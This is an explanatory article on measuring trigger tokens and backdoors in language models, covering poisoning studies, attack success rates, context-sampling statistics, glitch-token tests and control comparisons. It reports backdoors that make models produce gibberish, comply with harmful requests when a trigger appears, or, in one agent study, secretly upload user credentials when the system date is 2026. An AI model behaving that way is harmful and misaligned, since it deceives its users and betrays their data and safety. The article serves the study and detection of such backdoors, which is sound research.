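# How the choice of context affects the measured behaviour of trigger tokens in language models

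## What is a trigger token, and how is its effect measured?

A trigger token is a word or short string whose presence in the input changes what a language model does. For example, a model that otherwise answers normally may produce nonsense whenever a particular string follows the question, or may decline a harmless request because of a single word in it. Someone may have deliberately planted this link between trigger and behaviour through the model's training data or weights, in which case researchers call it a backdoor, or the model may have picked it up without anyone intending it. A trigger normally appears in a context, which is the rest of the input, including standing instructions, earlier conversation and the request itself. Any measurement of the trigger's effect is made in some context, so it may reflect the trigger, the context or both together.

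### From messages to tokens

Language models process text as tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these units, which come from a fixed vocabulary and can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or other short strings. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Despite its name, a "trigger token" can span several tokens.

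A chat model also only continues a sequence of tokens, as explained in *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains a widely used library for running models. The conversation is first stored as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for instructions to the model, "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Many systems add a tool role for search results or program output. A chat template joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens that mark each message's boundaries and role. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) defines such special tokens as tokens that have an assigned meaning and do not simply represent text. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

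These details matter in any test of a trigger because the template supplies part of the context. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both descend from the same base model, yet they mark the user's turn with different tokens. Some templates also add whole sentences. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduces the templates for two model families, LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA's template only wraps the user's message in role markers, while Dream's also inserts a default system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. An experimenter who types a sentence and a trigger into Dream is therefore testing the trigger after a system message they didn't write.

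### Planted, stated and unplanned triggers

To plant a backdoor, someone makes the training examples that contain the trigger show the unwanted behaviour and leaves the other examples normal. The trained model then behaves normally unless the trigger appears. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to image classifiers. In 2017, researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs in training pictures so that the classifier would misread signs with stickers. Early triggers for language models were fixed strings such as "cf". The review distinguishes these from triggers that are features of the text, such as its syntax, style or subject. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fires when the user expresses overt racism, and does so more often the stronger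 the racism is. Such a trigger contains no single string that an experimenter could move, shorten or respell, so most questions about position and spelling concern fixed strings.

A prompt can also set up a trigger without any training. *STAR* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to multiply the final answer by 2.1 if the sentence contains "cf". *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) examined such rules in the prompts of customised chatbots, whose users may not know the rules are there. Many stated rules are harmless, like the customer-service rule in *Test, then Route* (2026) that sends any message mentioning a refund to the billing department. The token in a stated rule fairly clearly does not act on its own, because "cf" has no special effect once the rule is deleted from the prompt. Only an experiment can show whether this is also true of a backdoor, which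 is stored in the model's weights.

Unplanned triggers are best known for causing needless refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question with an alarming verb. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the source of such refusals in safety training. When a model is trained to refuse a request for help with a fake testimonial video, it also learns to associate the harmless parts of the request, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", with refusal. The researchers removed the harmful content from such training requests and gave the harmless remainders to a Llama 3 model whose earlier safety behaviour had been removed. The model refused 3.6% of the remainders before new safety training, all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71% after training that also included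 ordinary helpful answers. Because the remainders are whole sentences, this result does not isolate the effect of any one word. However, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, raised refusals by appending single words to harmless prompts.

### Three rates

The usual figure for a planted trigger is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average. A scoring function F gives each output a value between 0 (the behaviour is absent) and 1 (it is fully present), and over N inputs with the trigger

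ASR = (1/N) × [F(output 1) + F(output 2) + … + F(output N)].

For a yes-or-no behaviour, this is a percentage. The intermediate values are for behaviours that come in degrees, such as how insulting a reply is.

A model that spouted nonsense all day would have a perfect ASR for a nonsense backdoor, so the figure needs company. Clean accuracy, as recent backdoor experiments use the term, is the share of inputs *without* the trigger on which the planted behaviour stays away. One minus clean accuracy gives the baseline rate, and ASR minus the baseline rate in the same context gives the trigger effect. (In older work on classifiers, clean accuracy meant something broader, namely how often the model classified ordinary inputs correctly.)

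Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs that do not produce the behaviour when a similar-looking string replaces the trigger. A model with a high ASR and a low near-trigger accuracy is responding to something less specific than the exact string, perhaps to any unusual word in that position.

### The gibberish experiment

The clearest example of such a measurement is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and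 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the data, and used three random seeds for each setting, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the planted behaviour was producing gibberish. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. In its account of the study, Anthropic explains that the researchers chose gibberish because it has a clear measure and they could check for it directly in a pretrained model, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after further training.

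The team tested each model on 300 clean text excerpts held out of training. The model continued every excerpt twice, once without the trigger and once with it appended. The two inputs form a minimal pair because they differ only in the trigger, so the excerpt without it serves as the baseline.

To score the continuations they used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

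perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] ).

If every token in a text had a probability of one in four, the text has a perplexity of 4. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, the study from which Souly's team took the gibberish backdoor, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) loosely interpret perplexity as the inverse of the average token's probability. On this reading, a value above 100 means that the average token had a probability of less than 1%. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and very high for random tokens.

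Souly and colleagues report the rise in perplexity, which is the average with the trigger minus the average without it. They count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, a threshold they chose based on how visibly the text had degraded, not on any theory. In Anthropic's charts, continuations without the trigger mostly have a perplexity between about 10 and 50. If a continuation starts at 25, a typical token has a probability of 4%. A rise of 50, to 75, lowers that probability to a little over 1%, and a rise of 200 lowers it to under 0.5%.

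By the end of training, the rise had passed 200 for every model size with either 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With 250, it finished at about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 or more for the others. With 500, it finished between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. The main finding was that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same 250 documents were enough for every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

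The failed runs put the same odd string after the same excerpts and ended with no comparable rise, so the oddness of the string cannot by itself account for the gibberish. The main weakness of the measure is that it is an average, so a mean rise of 240 could come from moderate damage to all 300 continuations or from total collapse in some of them. Zhang and colleagues had instead counted gibberish replies, which they defined as those with a perplexity above 100 under a separate model. Their poisoned chat models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, those models were indistinguishable from unpoisoned ones in perplexity.

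### From gibberish to broken refusals

Gibberish is a crude behaviour because it breaks the output more than it redirects it. Souly and colleagues therefore also planted a switch from English to German in Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate training states. The trigger was a phrase of three Latin-looking words. ASR came close to 100% and clean accuracy did not fall. In one set of runs, near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat right after poisoning, meaning that similar phrases sometimes switched the language too, but it recovered with further training on clean text.

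Their last main experiment was on fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions paired with refusals, and harmful questions followed by the three-word trigger and paired with compliant answers. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came after them. A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply complied. ASR again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

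One such model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger followed them. Its clean accuracy was 100%, meaning it complied with none of the requests without the trigger. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, meaning it complied 7% of the time when the request came with a lookalike phrase. The trigger effect on these questions is very clear, but the team had kept only questions that the original Llama model refused, so the starting point was close to zero by design.

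A poisoned model can have 100% clean accuracy and still differ from the original model in other ways. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, the original model refused 6% and the poisoned one 39%. Most of that increase is probably unrelated to the backdoor, because a comparison model fine-tuned without poison refused 29%.

The planted links were also less durable than one might expect from their ASR. Further training on clean text weakened the German switch in Pythia. In a version of the switch planted in GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced ASR to below 30%. Anthropic says nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complicated behaviours.

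### The trigger's place in the input

The backdoor worked on varied text in these tests, so it does not depend on one sentence or subject. One published sample begins as a scientific paper and another as the copyright header of a source-code file, and both turn into gibberish after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues also varied the format, with poisoned documents that imitated the chat templates of five existing models. None of these templates matched the one their own models used after training, but the gibberish backdoor still worked.

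The trigger's position hardly varied. In the gibberish test, it came immediately before the model's output. In the fine-tuning test, it came after the harmful request, at the end of the user's message, separated from the reply only by the template's markers. Even in the poisoned texts for Pythia, where the trigger could appear anywhere in a passage, the German started directly after it. Neither the gibberish test nor the refusal test put the trigger in a system message, in a tool's output, or several paragraphs before the end. This gap was common at the time. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, earlier studies had not examined where in an instruction the trigger works best, what happens when its position in use differs from its position in training, or whether part of the trigger is enough.

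A model that has learned to produce gibberish after the trigger string could score exactly the same on all 300 excerpts as a model that has learned to do so only when the string is at the very end of the input. The scores therefore can't show whether the token acts on its own or only in the contexts tested.

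## What can a test in one fixed context show?

A test in one fixed context can show that a trigger changes what the model does in that context. Repeating the test does not show whether the trigger would have the same effect after another request or in another task. To find out, the experimenter needs either to test more contexts or to have a good reason to think that the context makes no difference.

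### The trigger effect in a given context

For a context c, the trigger effect is

Δ(c) = P(behaviour | trigger, c) − P(behaviour | c).

ASR and the baseline rate are estimates of these two probabilities from repeated runs. The effect has no value until someone has chosen c.

If Δ(c) differs between contexts, it is also useful to know its mean over some population of contexts and its spread around that mean, usually given as a standard deviation. Both depend on the population. For example, a trigger that works only in questions about cooking has a large mean effect on a recipe site and almost no effect in a bank's chatbot, even if both run the same model.

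Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, call the same difference ΔASR but set negative values to zero. A trigger that made a model *less* likely to misbehave would therefore score the same as one that had no effect.

### Four claims about a trigger

People who write that a trigger "works" may mean any of four things, and each needs different data.

| Claim | In symbols | Data needed |
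|---|---|---|
| It works here | Δ(c) > 0 for one context c | Repeated runs with and without the trigger in that context |
| It works on average | The mean of Δ(c) over a population of contexts is above 0 | Such runs in a random sample of contexts from the population |
| It works in every context | Δ(c) > 0 for every c in the population | Runs in all the contexts, or knowledge of the mechanism inside the model |
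| It works with no context | Δ(c) > 0 when c is empty | Runs with the trigger alone and runs with an empty input |

No sample of successes can prove that a trigger works in every context, though one clear failure would disprove it. If a trigger failed in 1% of contexts, a random sample of 300 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So even if all 300 excerpts in the gibberish test had turned into gibberish, the trigger could still fail on about one similar excerpt in a hundred. The sample sets no limit on the failure rate in contexts unlike those excerpts, such as a long conversation.

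The claim about no context is hard to test. Even a trigger sent to a chat model on its own arrives inside the chat template, sometimes after a default system message. Models without a chat template commonly receive at least a start-of-text marker. Some behaviours also can't occur without other text. For example, a model can't comply with a harmful request unless the prompt contains one.

The nearest feasible test compares the trigger alone in the template with an empty message in the same template. This measures Δ(c) in one rather unusual context, where the trigger is at both the start and the end of the message. A large effect in this context may not carry over to ordinary conversation, and a trigger that has no effect here could still have one elsewhere.

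### A worked example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a suspected trigger makes an assistant refuse harmless requests. An experimenter asks for a soup recipe 100 times without the trigger and 100 times with it. The assistant refuses 2% of the time without the trigger and 90% of the time with it, so the effect is 88 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

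√(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% interval of 88 ± 6.5 points. The trigger clearly works after a request for a soup recipe.

The experimenter then repeats the test with four other requests. The effect is 85 points for a travel question, 10 for summarising an email, 0 for fixing a piece of code and 2 for a translation. The mean of the five effects is 37 points and their standard deviation is about 45, so the standard error of the mean is 45/√5, or roughly 20. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 37 ± 56 points, or −19 to 93. These results are compatible with both a trigger that does nothing on average and one that nearly always works.

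Asking for the soup recipe 10,000 times with the trigger and 10,000 times without it would shrink the ±6.5 to ±0.65. It would not narrow the ±56, because nearly all of that width comes from differences between the requests. Testing more requests would narrow it considerably. If the experimenter had spread the five tests' 1,000 runs over 100 different requests, running each five times with the trigger and five times without it, the interval would have been about ±9, assuming the effects varied as much as they do here.

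Even ±56 is too optimistic if the experimenter picked the five requests by hand, because the calculation assumes a random draw. Angus Grieve-Smith, who blogs about language and technology, likewise warns that significance tests in general require a representative sample.

The mean effect of 37 points isn't very informative, because none of the five requests has an effect near it. The trigger works very well for the soup and travel requests and barely or not at all for the other three. It would be more useful to publish all five effects and look for what the soup and travel requests have in common.

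### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists had the same problem with their choice of words. Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) criticised how his field analysed experiments on language. It used an earlier thought experiment by Coleman, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells. Suppose that people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter tests a group of people on a sample of nouns and verbs and finds that nouns are significantly easier. Another uses a different sample and finds that verbs are significantly easier.

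Both findings are correct for the words tested, but the experimenters were wrong to generalise them to all nouns and verbs. Statisticians call a factor *random* if its values are a sample from a larger population they want to draw conclusions about, and *fixed* if their conclusions cover only the values in the experiment or if the choice of values makes no difference. Both experimenters treated the people as a sample but the words as the whole language. Testing more people would only have made them more confident in their contradictory conclusions.

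In a trigger test, the contexts correspond to the words and the repeated runs to the people. A hundred runs provide slightly weaker evidence than a hundred people, because the runs all come from a single model, while the people differ from one another.

Clark's remedy was a statistic that takes both kinds of variation into account. F₁ compares the size of an effect with its variation across people, F₂ compares it with the variation across words, and

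min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂).

The result is always smaller than the smaller of the two, so a very consistent effect across people can't make up for an erratic one across words. With F₁ = 50 and F₂ = 2, for instance, min F′ is only 1.9. An example in slides by Schuurman (2011) shows the difference this can make: an effect that was significant across people and marginally significant across items had a p-value of 0.195 under min F′, well short of significance. (Many researchers now use mixed models instead, as Baayen recommended in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*.)

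In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson tried the tests on simulated data. They confirmed that F₁ or F₂ alone could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. But the remedy, min F′, was very conservative when the items varied little, so it can miss real effects.

Another reply, which Schuurman attributes to Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), is that experimenters often do not sample their words at random. They match the words across conditions, or counterbalance them so that each word appears in every condition, and this greatly reduces the bias. Trigger tests already have this protection, because a minimal pair compares each context with itself. This cancels out differences in baseline rates between contexts, but not differences in the trigger *effect*. In the invented example, the effects range from 0 to 88 points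 even though they all come from perfectly matched inputs.

A more philosophical objection is that researchers need not generalise from a sample at all, because they start with a hypothesis and use the data only to test it. Yarkoni attributes this view to his fellow psychologist Lakens in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*. On this view, someone who believes that a trigger works in every context could test that belief in any one of them. A failure would count heavily against the belief, but a success would support it only weakly, because the much narrower hypothesis that the trigger works in this one context predicts the same result.

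Yarkoni assumes by default that a finding holds only in situations identical or very similar to the one tested (quoted by Andrew Gelman in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*). This is sensible, but with language models it is hard to know which situations are similar.

### Small changes in wording

Ball and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tasks so simple that rewording them should have made no difference. In one task, the model had to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches. They ran each version 500 times with freshly drawn lists. For lists of 15 items, GPT-4 gave the right answer 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% of the time when it came after. Replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" in lists of 20 items lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%.

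With 500 runs, the usual margin of error for the 61.2% is about 4 points, much less than the 27-point difference between the two wordings. Ball and colleagues therefore treat this margin as only a lower bound on the real uncertainty. It covers the random choice of lists but not the experimenter's choice of wording.

The same data contain a real case of Clark's contradictory experimenters. The researchers also raised each item's chance of being a mango from 50% to 70%. This lowered accuracy by 17 to 29 points in lists of 10, 15 and 20 items, but raised it by 7 points in lists of 30 and 5 points in lists of 40. All five differences were statistically significant. An experimenter who tested only short lists would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who tested only long lists, even with 500 runs per condition.

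Small models, at least, are still sensitive to incidental wording, though GPT-4's counting errors may well not occur in its successors. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and had each model answer as a described persona. They wrote five equivalent versions of the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options. In most of the models, rewording the instruction or changing the option symbols changed the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. For a substantial share of the items, such changes explained more of the variation in the answers than the choice of persona did.

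Neither study tested a trigger, but their results make it unsafe to assume that two contexts are interchangeable just because a person would treat them alike.

### A trigger outside the task it was trained for

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on a planted trigger in a new context. In *The Ripple Effect*, they planted a trigger in one task and tested it in others. Their models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5) are much older and smaller than current chat models, and in these experiments the models classified texts instead of conversing.

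The researchers first trained each model to label film reviews as positive or negative. In 1% of the training reviews, they replaced the first word with a trigger such as "Trump" and changed the label to the one they wanted the trigger to produce. On test reviews with this trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.96% for every model. They then replaced the classification head, the final part of the model that turns its internal representation of a text into a label. They trained the new head for a different task and left the rest of the model unchanged.

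One of the new tasks was to sort encyclopedia entries from the DBPedia dataset into 14 classes. A BERT model whose trigger originally meant "negative" put 6.09% of the ordinary entries into the class "Animal". When the researchers replaced the first word of each entry with the trigger, "Trump", the model put 99.88% of them there. The trigger effect on the answer "Animal" is therefore about 94 percentage points, and the word's ordinary meaning can hardly explain it.

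Because nobody had planted the answer "Animal", there was no target label for which to calculate an ASR. The team instead compared the whole distribution of answers with the trigger, P, to the distribution without it, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all the classes x. The divergence is zero if the trigger leaves the distribution unchanged. In this case it was 2.79, nearly all of it from the one class: 0.9988 × ln(0.9988/0.0609) ≈ 2.79. The advantage of this measure in an unfamiliar context is that the experimenter doesn't have to guess beforehand what the trigger will do.

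The new behaviour varied from task to task. When the models judged whether sentences were linguistically acceptable, they labelled most sentences with the trigger as acceptable if the planted label had been positive and as unacceptable if it had been negative. In a task about gender, they labelled most texts with the trigger as "Female" whichever label the researchers had planted. This is probably because the poisoned model gives all texts with the trigger a similar internal representation, and each new head assigns that representation to whichever class is closest.

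This trigger had an effect well beyond its original task, but the context determined what that effect was. The ASR of nearly 100% on film reviews was accurate, but it would not have helped anyone predict "Animal". The contexts were also alike in one important way, because the trigger replaced the first word in training and in every test.

Earlier, Meade and colleagues found that triggers produced by an optimisation algorithm transferred to new harmful requests on some models, but did not transfer reliably from one model to another.

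### Testing glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are a kind of unplanned trigger, and researchers usually test them in a few set contexts. These tokens are in a model's vocabulary but rarely occurred in its training text, often because the tokenizer was trained on different data. They may cause the model to hallucinate or produce garbled text when they appear in the input. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front.

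Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these tokens automatically. They use the model's weights to select the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, then test each candidate with three prompts. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows it doing so in a long series of trials. Another presents an assistant that explains what a phrase means and begins its answers by repeating the phrase. The third repeats the token over and over. An ordinary token is very likely to come next in all three. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo confirm a candidate as a glitch token only if the model gives it a probability below 1% at every step, on all three prompts.

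The test uses several prompts because quotation marks and spaces can distort the result. A model may repeat a word without its leading space, which makes it a different token, or a token that starts with punctuation may partly merge with a quotation mark. With a single prompt, either could look like an inability to repeat the token. Varying the quotes and spaces reduces these false positives, and turning off random sampling removes another source of noise. The prompts need no chat template, so they suit models without chat training.

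Because the test takes the maximum probability across three prompts, a token passes if the model repeats it after any one of them. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass but still cause incorrect behaviour, mainly because the threshold is strict and the prompts are repetitive. A token can also fail even though the model clearly saw it in training. In the model Jamba, for example, the marker for the start of a text has a repetition probability of about one in a hundred million. The marker normally occurs only in the input, so the model doesn't normally learn to produce it.

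The number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on the test. Land and Bartolo tested 639 preselected candidates in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and confirmed 20. *GlitchProber* (2024) applied a single repetition task to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and identified 6,425. Preselection probably explains little of this gap, because when Land and Bartolo tested nearly the entire vocabulary of another model, OLMo, they confirmed only 191 tokens, up from 175. The remaining explanations are differences in the prompts, the criterion for failure and possibly the version of Llama 2, but their effects can't be separated from the totals alone.

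A repetition test also covers only one of the tasks a model might fail with a token. *GlitchProber* notes that symptoms may vary between tasks, and *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) tests spelling and length as well as repetition.

### When a fixed context is enough

Keeping the context fixed is still useful because, if only the trigger changes, any difference between the two sets of runs comes from the trigger or from chance. More runs reduce the part due to chance. Repeated runs matter because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one reply per prompt can mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt.

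A fixed context also makes models comparable. Souly and colleagues could relate the damage in their 72 models to the number of poisoned documents because they used the same test for all 72. A well-chosen context can also avoid known errors. To test closed models, whose weights they couldn't inspect, Land and Bartolo asked each model to reformat a list of strings in Python code without changing the strings. Many other prompts worked, but they found that this one avoided false positives more clearly.

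Clark's objection does not apply to a conclusion that is only about the context tested. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on his argument, makes the related point that treating test materials as fixed is not always an error. For example, a company whose product always uses the same system message mainly needs to know what a trigger does under that message, although its tests must still vary the users' requests.

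A test in one context can also prove that an effect exists. In the invented example, the 88 points for the soup recipe would justify investigating the model, whatever happens with other requests. But the test cannot rule out an effect in other contexts. An experimenter who tested only the request to fix a piece of code would have found no effect and might have declared the same model clean.

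## Which comparisons show that the token caused the behaviour?

A minimal pair can show that inserting a string changed what a model did in one context, but the change could have several explanations. The string might disturb any model, even an unpoisoned one. A different string in the same place might have worked as well. If the inputs with and without the trigger are not a true minimal pair, a difference between the requests may have caused the change. If the behaviour doesn't appear at all, the trigger may never have reached the model. Each of these possibilities needs its own comparison.

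### The same text in a clean model

The simplest way to find out whether a text would disturb any model is to give it to a clean one. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* with text classifiers of the time, such as BERT. For each attack, they trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then gave both models the same test texts, all containing the trigger.

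The comparison covered three attacks. One inserts fixed words, another rewrites the text with a particular sentence structure, and the third rewrites it in a style such as that of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. In the two rewriting attacks, the trigger is the structure or the style.

Most of the style attack's apparent success did not come from a backdoor. The attack had an ASR between 89.6% and 98.0% on the poisoned models, but the clean models, which were trained without any poisoned examples, gave the attacker's chosen label to between 79.3% and 90.8% of the same texts.

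Shen and colleagues proposed a corrected measure, the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = | ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model |,

where both models receive the same texts with the trigger. For the style attack on BERT, the difference was between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points on a hate-speech dataset. On film reviews and news articles it was between 6 and 18 points across the three classifiers tested. The sentence-structure attack kept more of its strength. On film reviews, BERT's ASR was 98.2% when poisoned and 25.5% when clean, a difference of 72.7 points. Inserted words did best, with 100% against 8.9%.

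Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high rates in clean models. Rewriting can produce strange text unlike anything in the training data, which a classifier may well get wrong. 21.1% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry were of this kind, according to a test based on perplexity. Rewriting can also change what a text means. One rewritten review reads "this is the lame horror, but it is lame", and the attacker's label was "negative". A model that chooses this label is right, but ASR counts the answer as a successful attack.

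The inserted-word result is the most relevant to trigger tokens, and it is reassuring. A short string leaves the rest of the text intact, so it is less likely to change the meaning. Comparing against a clean model still matters when the planted behaviour is something ordinary models do anyway, such as refusing a request or choosing one of two labels, but it matters less when an ordinary model would almost never produce the behaviour by accident.

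ASRD has two weaknesses. It takes an absolute value, so a trigger that made the poisoned model *less* likely than the clean one to give the target label would also get a positive score. It also uses only inputs with the trigger, so a model that misbehaved all the time would score as well as one that misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

### The same request with a different year

To rule out differences between requests, both halves of a comparison need to contain the same ones. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, did this with a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The trigger was the year 2026 in the system message. When it appeared, the poisoned agent issued the command the user wanted and added another that would upload the user's credentials to outside storage. (The storage address did not exist, and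 no real system was involved.)

The test conversations, none of which had appeared in training, came in pairs that made the same request and differed only in the year in the system message. The team tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with three versions of the poisoned training for each, on 1,000 conversations dated 2026, the trigger year, and 1,000 with earlier dates. The six poisoned models issued the malicious command in 99.6% to 99.9% of the 2026 conversations and in at most 0.6% of those with earlier dates. The difficulty or subject of the requests can't explain this gap.

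Pallakonda and colleagues also trained a model of each size on the same source conversations without the poisoned half. These models never issued the malicious command, whatever the year. They chose the right command for ordinary requests about as often as the poisoned models did (87.7% against 88.0% for the smaller size after the basic version of the training). Because they had learned the same task as the poisoned models, they are a better control than the untrained originals, which scored only 57.3% and 60.4%.

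The control is imperfect because removing half of the examples also shortens the training. It also removes every example of the malicious command, so this comparison alone can't show whether a model learned to issue the command specifically in 2026 or just learned the command. The paired conversations can show this. In 161 further training runs, 63 models reached an ASR of at least 90%, but 25 of those also issued the command in more than 2% of conversations without the trigger, so they had tied it only loosely to the year.

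Even a perfect pair tests only the two values in it. The earlier years in the data were 2018, 2020 and 2022 to 2025, and 2026 was the only trigger year. A model that reacts only to 2026 would give the same results as one that reacts to any year after 2025, or to any year that did not appear with ordinary behaviour in the data. Conversations dated 2027 and 2019 would distinguish these possibilities.

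### Four cells

Both comparisons fit into one design with four cells: a clean and a backdoored model, each with and without the trigger. The part of the effect that belongs to the backdoor is

(backdoored with trigger − backdoored without) − (clean with trigger − clean without).

The first bracket is the trigger effect in the backdoored model, and the second is the effect of the same string in a clean model. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reported results for all four cells for a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The trigger was a meaningless string of letters and digits, and the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. They used 115 requests from the HarmBench collection and 50 from the AdvBench collection. The table shows their results and those of Pallakonda and colleagues in percent, with the formula's result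 in the last column.

| Test | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Due to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues, smaller model, basic training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Fogel and colleagues, HarmBench | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| The same with a second trigger | 2.6 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 61.8 |
| Fogel and colleagues, AdvBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |

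The correction is small here but still worth making, as the second trigger shows. It raised the clean model's compliance from 2.6% to 7.8%. That is only six more harmful answers across 115 requests, so it may be chance. If the effect is real, about five of the 67 points are not due to the backdoor.

The condition without the trigger matters more in another experiment by the same team. They added a new component to an older DeepSeek chat model and planted a backdoor in it. The attack success rate (ASR) was 79.5% with the trigger, but the backdoored model also complied with 23.9% of the harmful requests without it, so the trigger effect was 55.6 percentage points.

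The clean models in the table differ in their training. Fogel and colleagues used the model as its developer had released it, while Pallakonda's team used one with comparable extra training. Extra training can change a model's behaviour even without poison. For example, Souly and colleagues' unpoisoned comparison model refused requests needlessly. A clean model with matched training is therefore the better control.

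### Other tokens in the same place

All four cells can show the expected results even if the model has learned to react to almost any odd ending. To test for this, the experimenter replaces the trigger with other strings. In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a large test of this kind. They planted backdoors in six open models: three Llama models (1, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion), OLMo-3 (7 billion) and Gemma-3 (12 billion). One planted behaviour was again compliance with harmful requests, and one of the triggers was "pls" at the end of the request.

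Without the single-token trigger, most of the models did not show the planted behaviour. With a trigger, the attack also worked on three sets of harmful requests that were not used in training. By the standards of the previous section, this is good evidence because the effect carried over to new contexts.

The team then replaced the planted trigger with each of a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. The planted trigger had a high ASR on most of the models, reaching the high nineties on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-3 12B, but many other tokens also had a high ASR. On Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle of the list, so thousands of other strings worked about as well or better. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the training had made the models broadly easy to unlock, not just with the planted trigger.

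The minimal pair still shows that adding "pls" caused those models to comply. But the explanation "the model has learned to react to this token" is too specific, at least for Qwen3 4B. Success on new requests now has two possible explanations as well. A trigger may work in many contexts because the model recognises it anywhere, or because almost any addition would work there. Testing more tokens can separate these explanations, which testing more contexts can't do.

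The comparison with random tokens also gives a simple significance test. If the trigger is no more effective than a token drawn at random, the probability that it ranks as high as it does is

p = (1 + number of random tokens that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random tokens).

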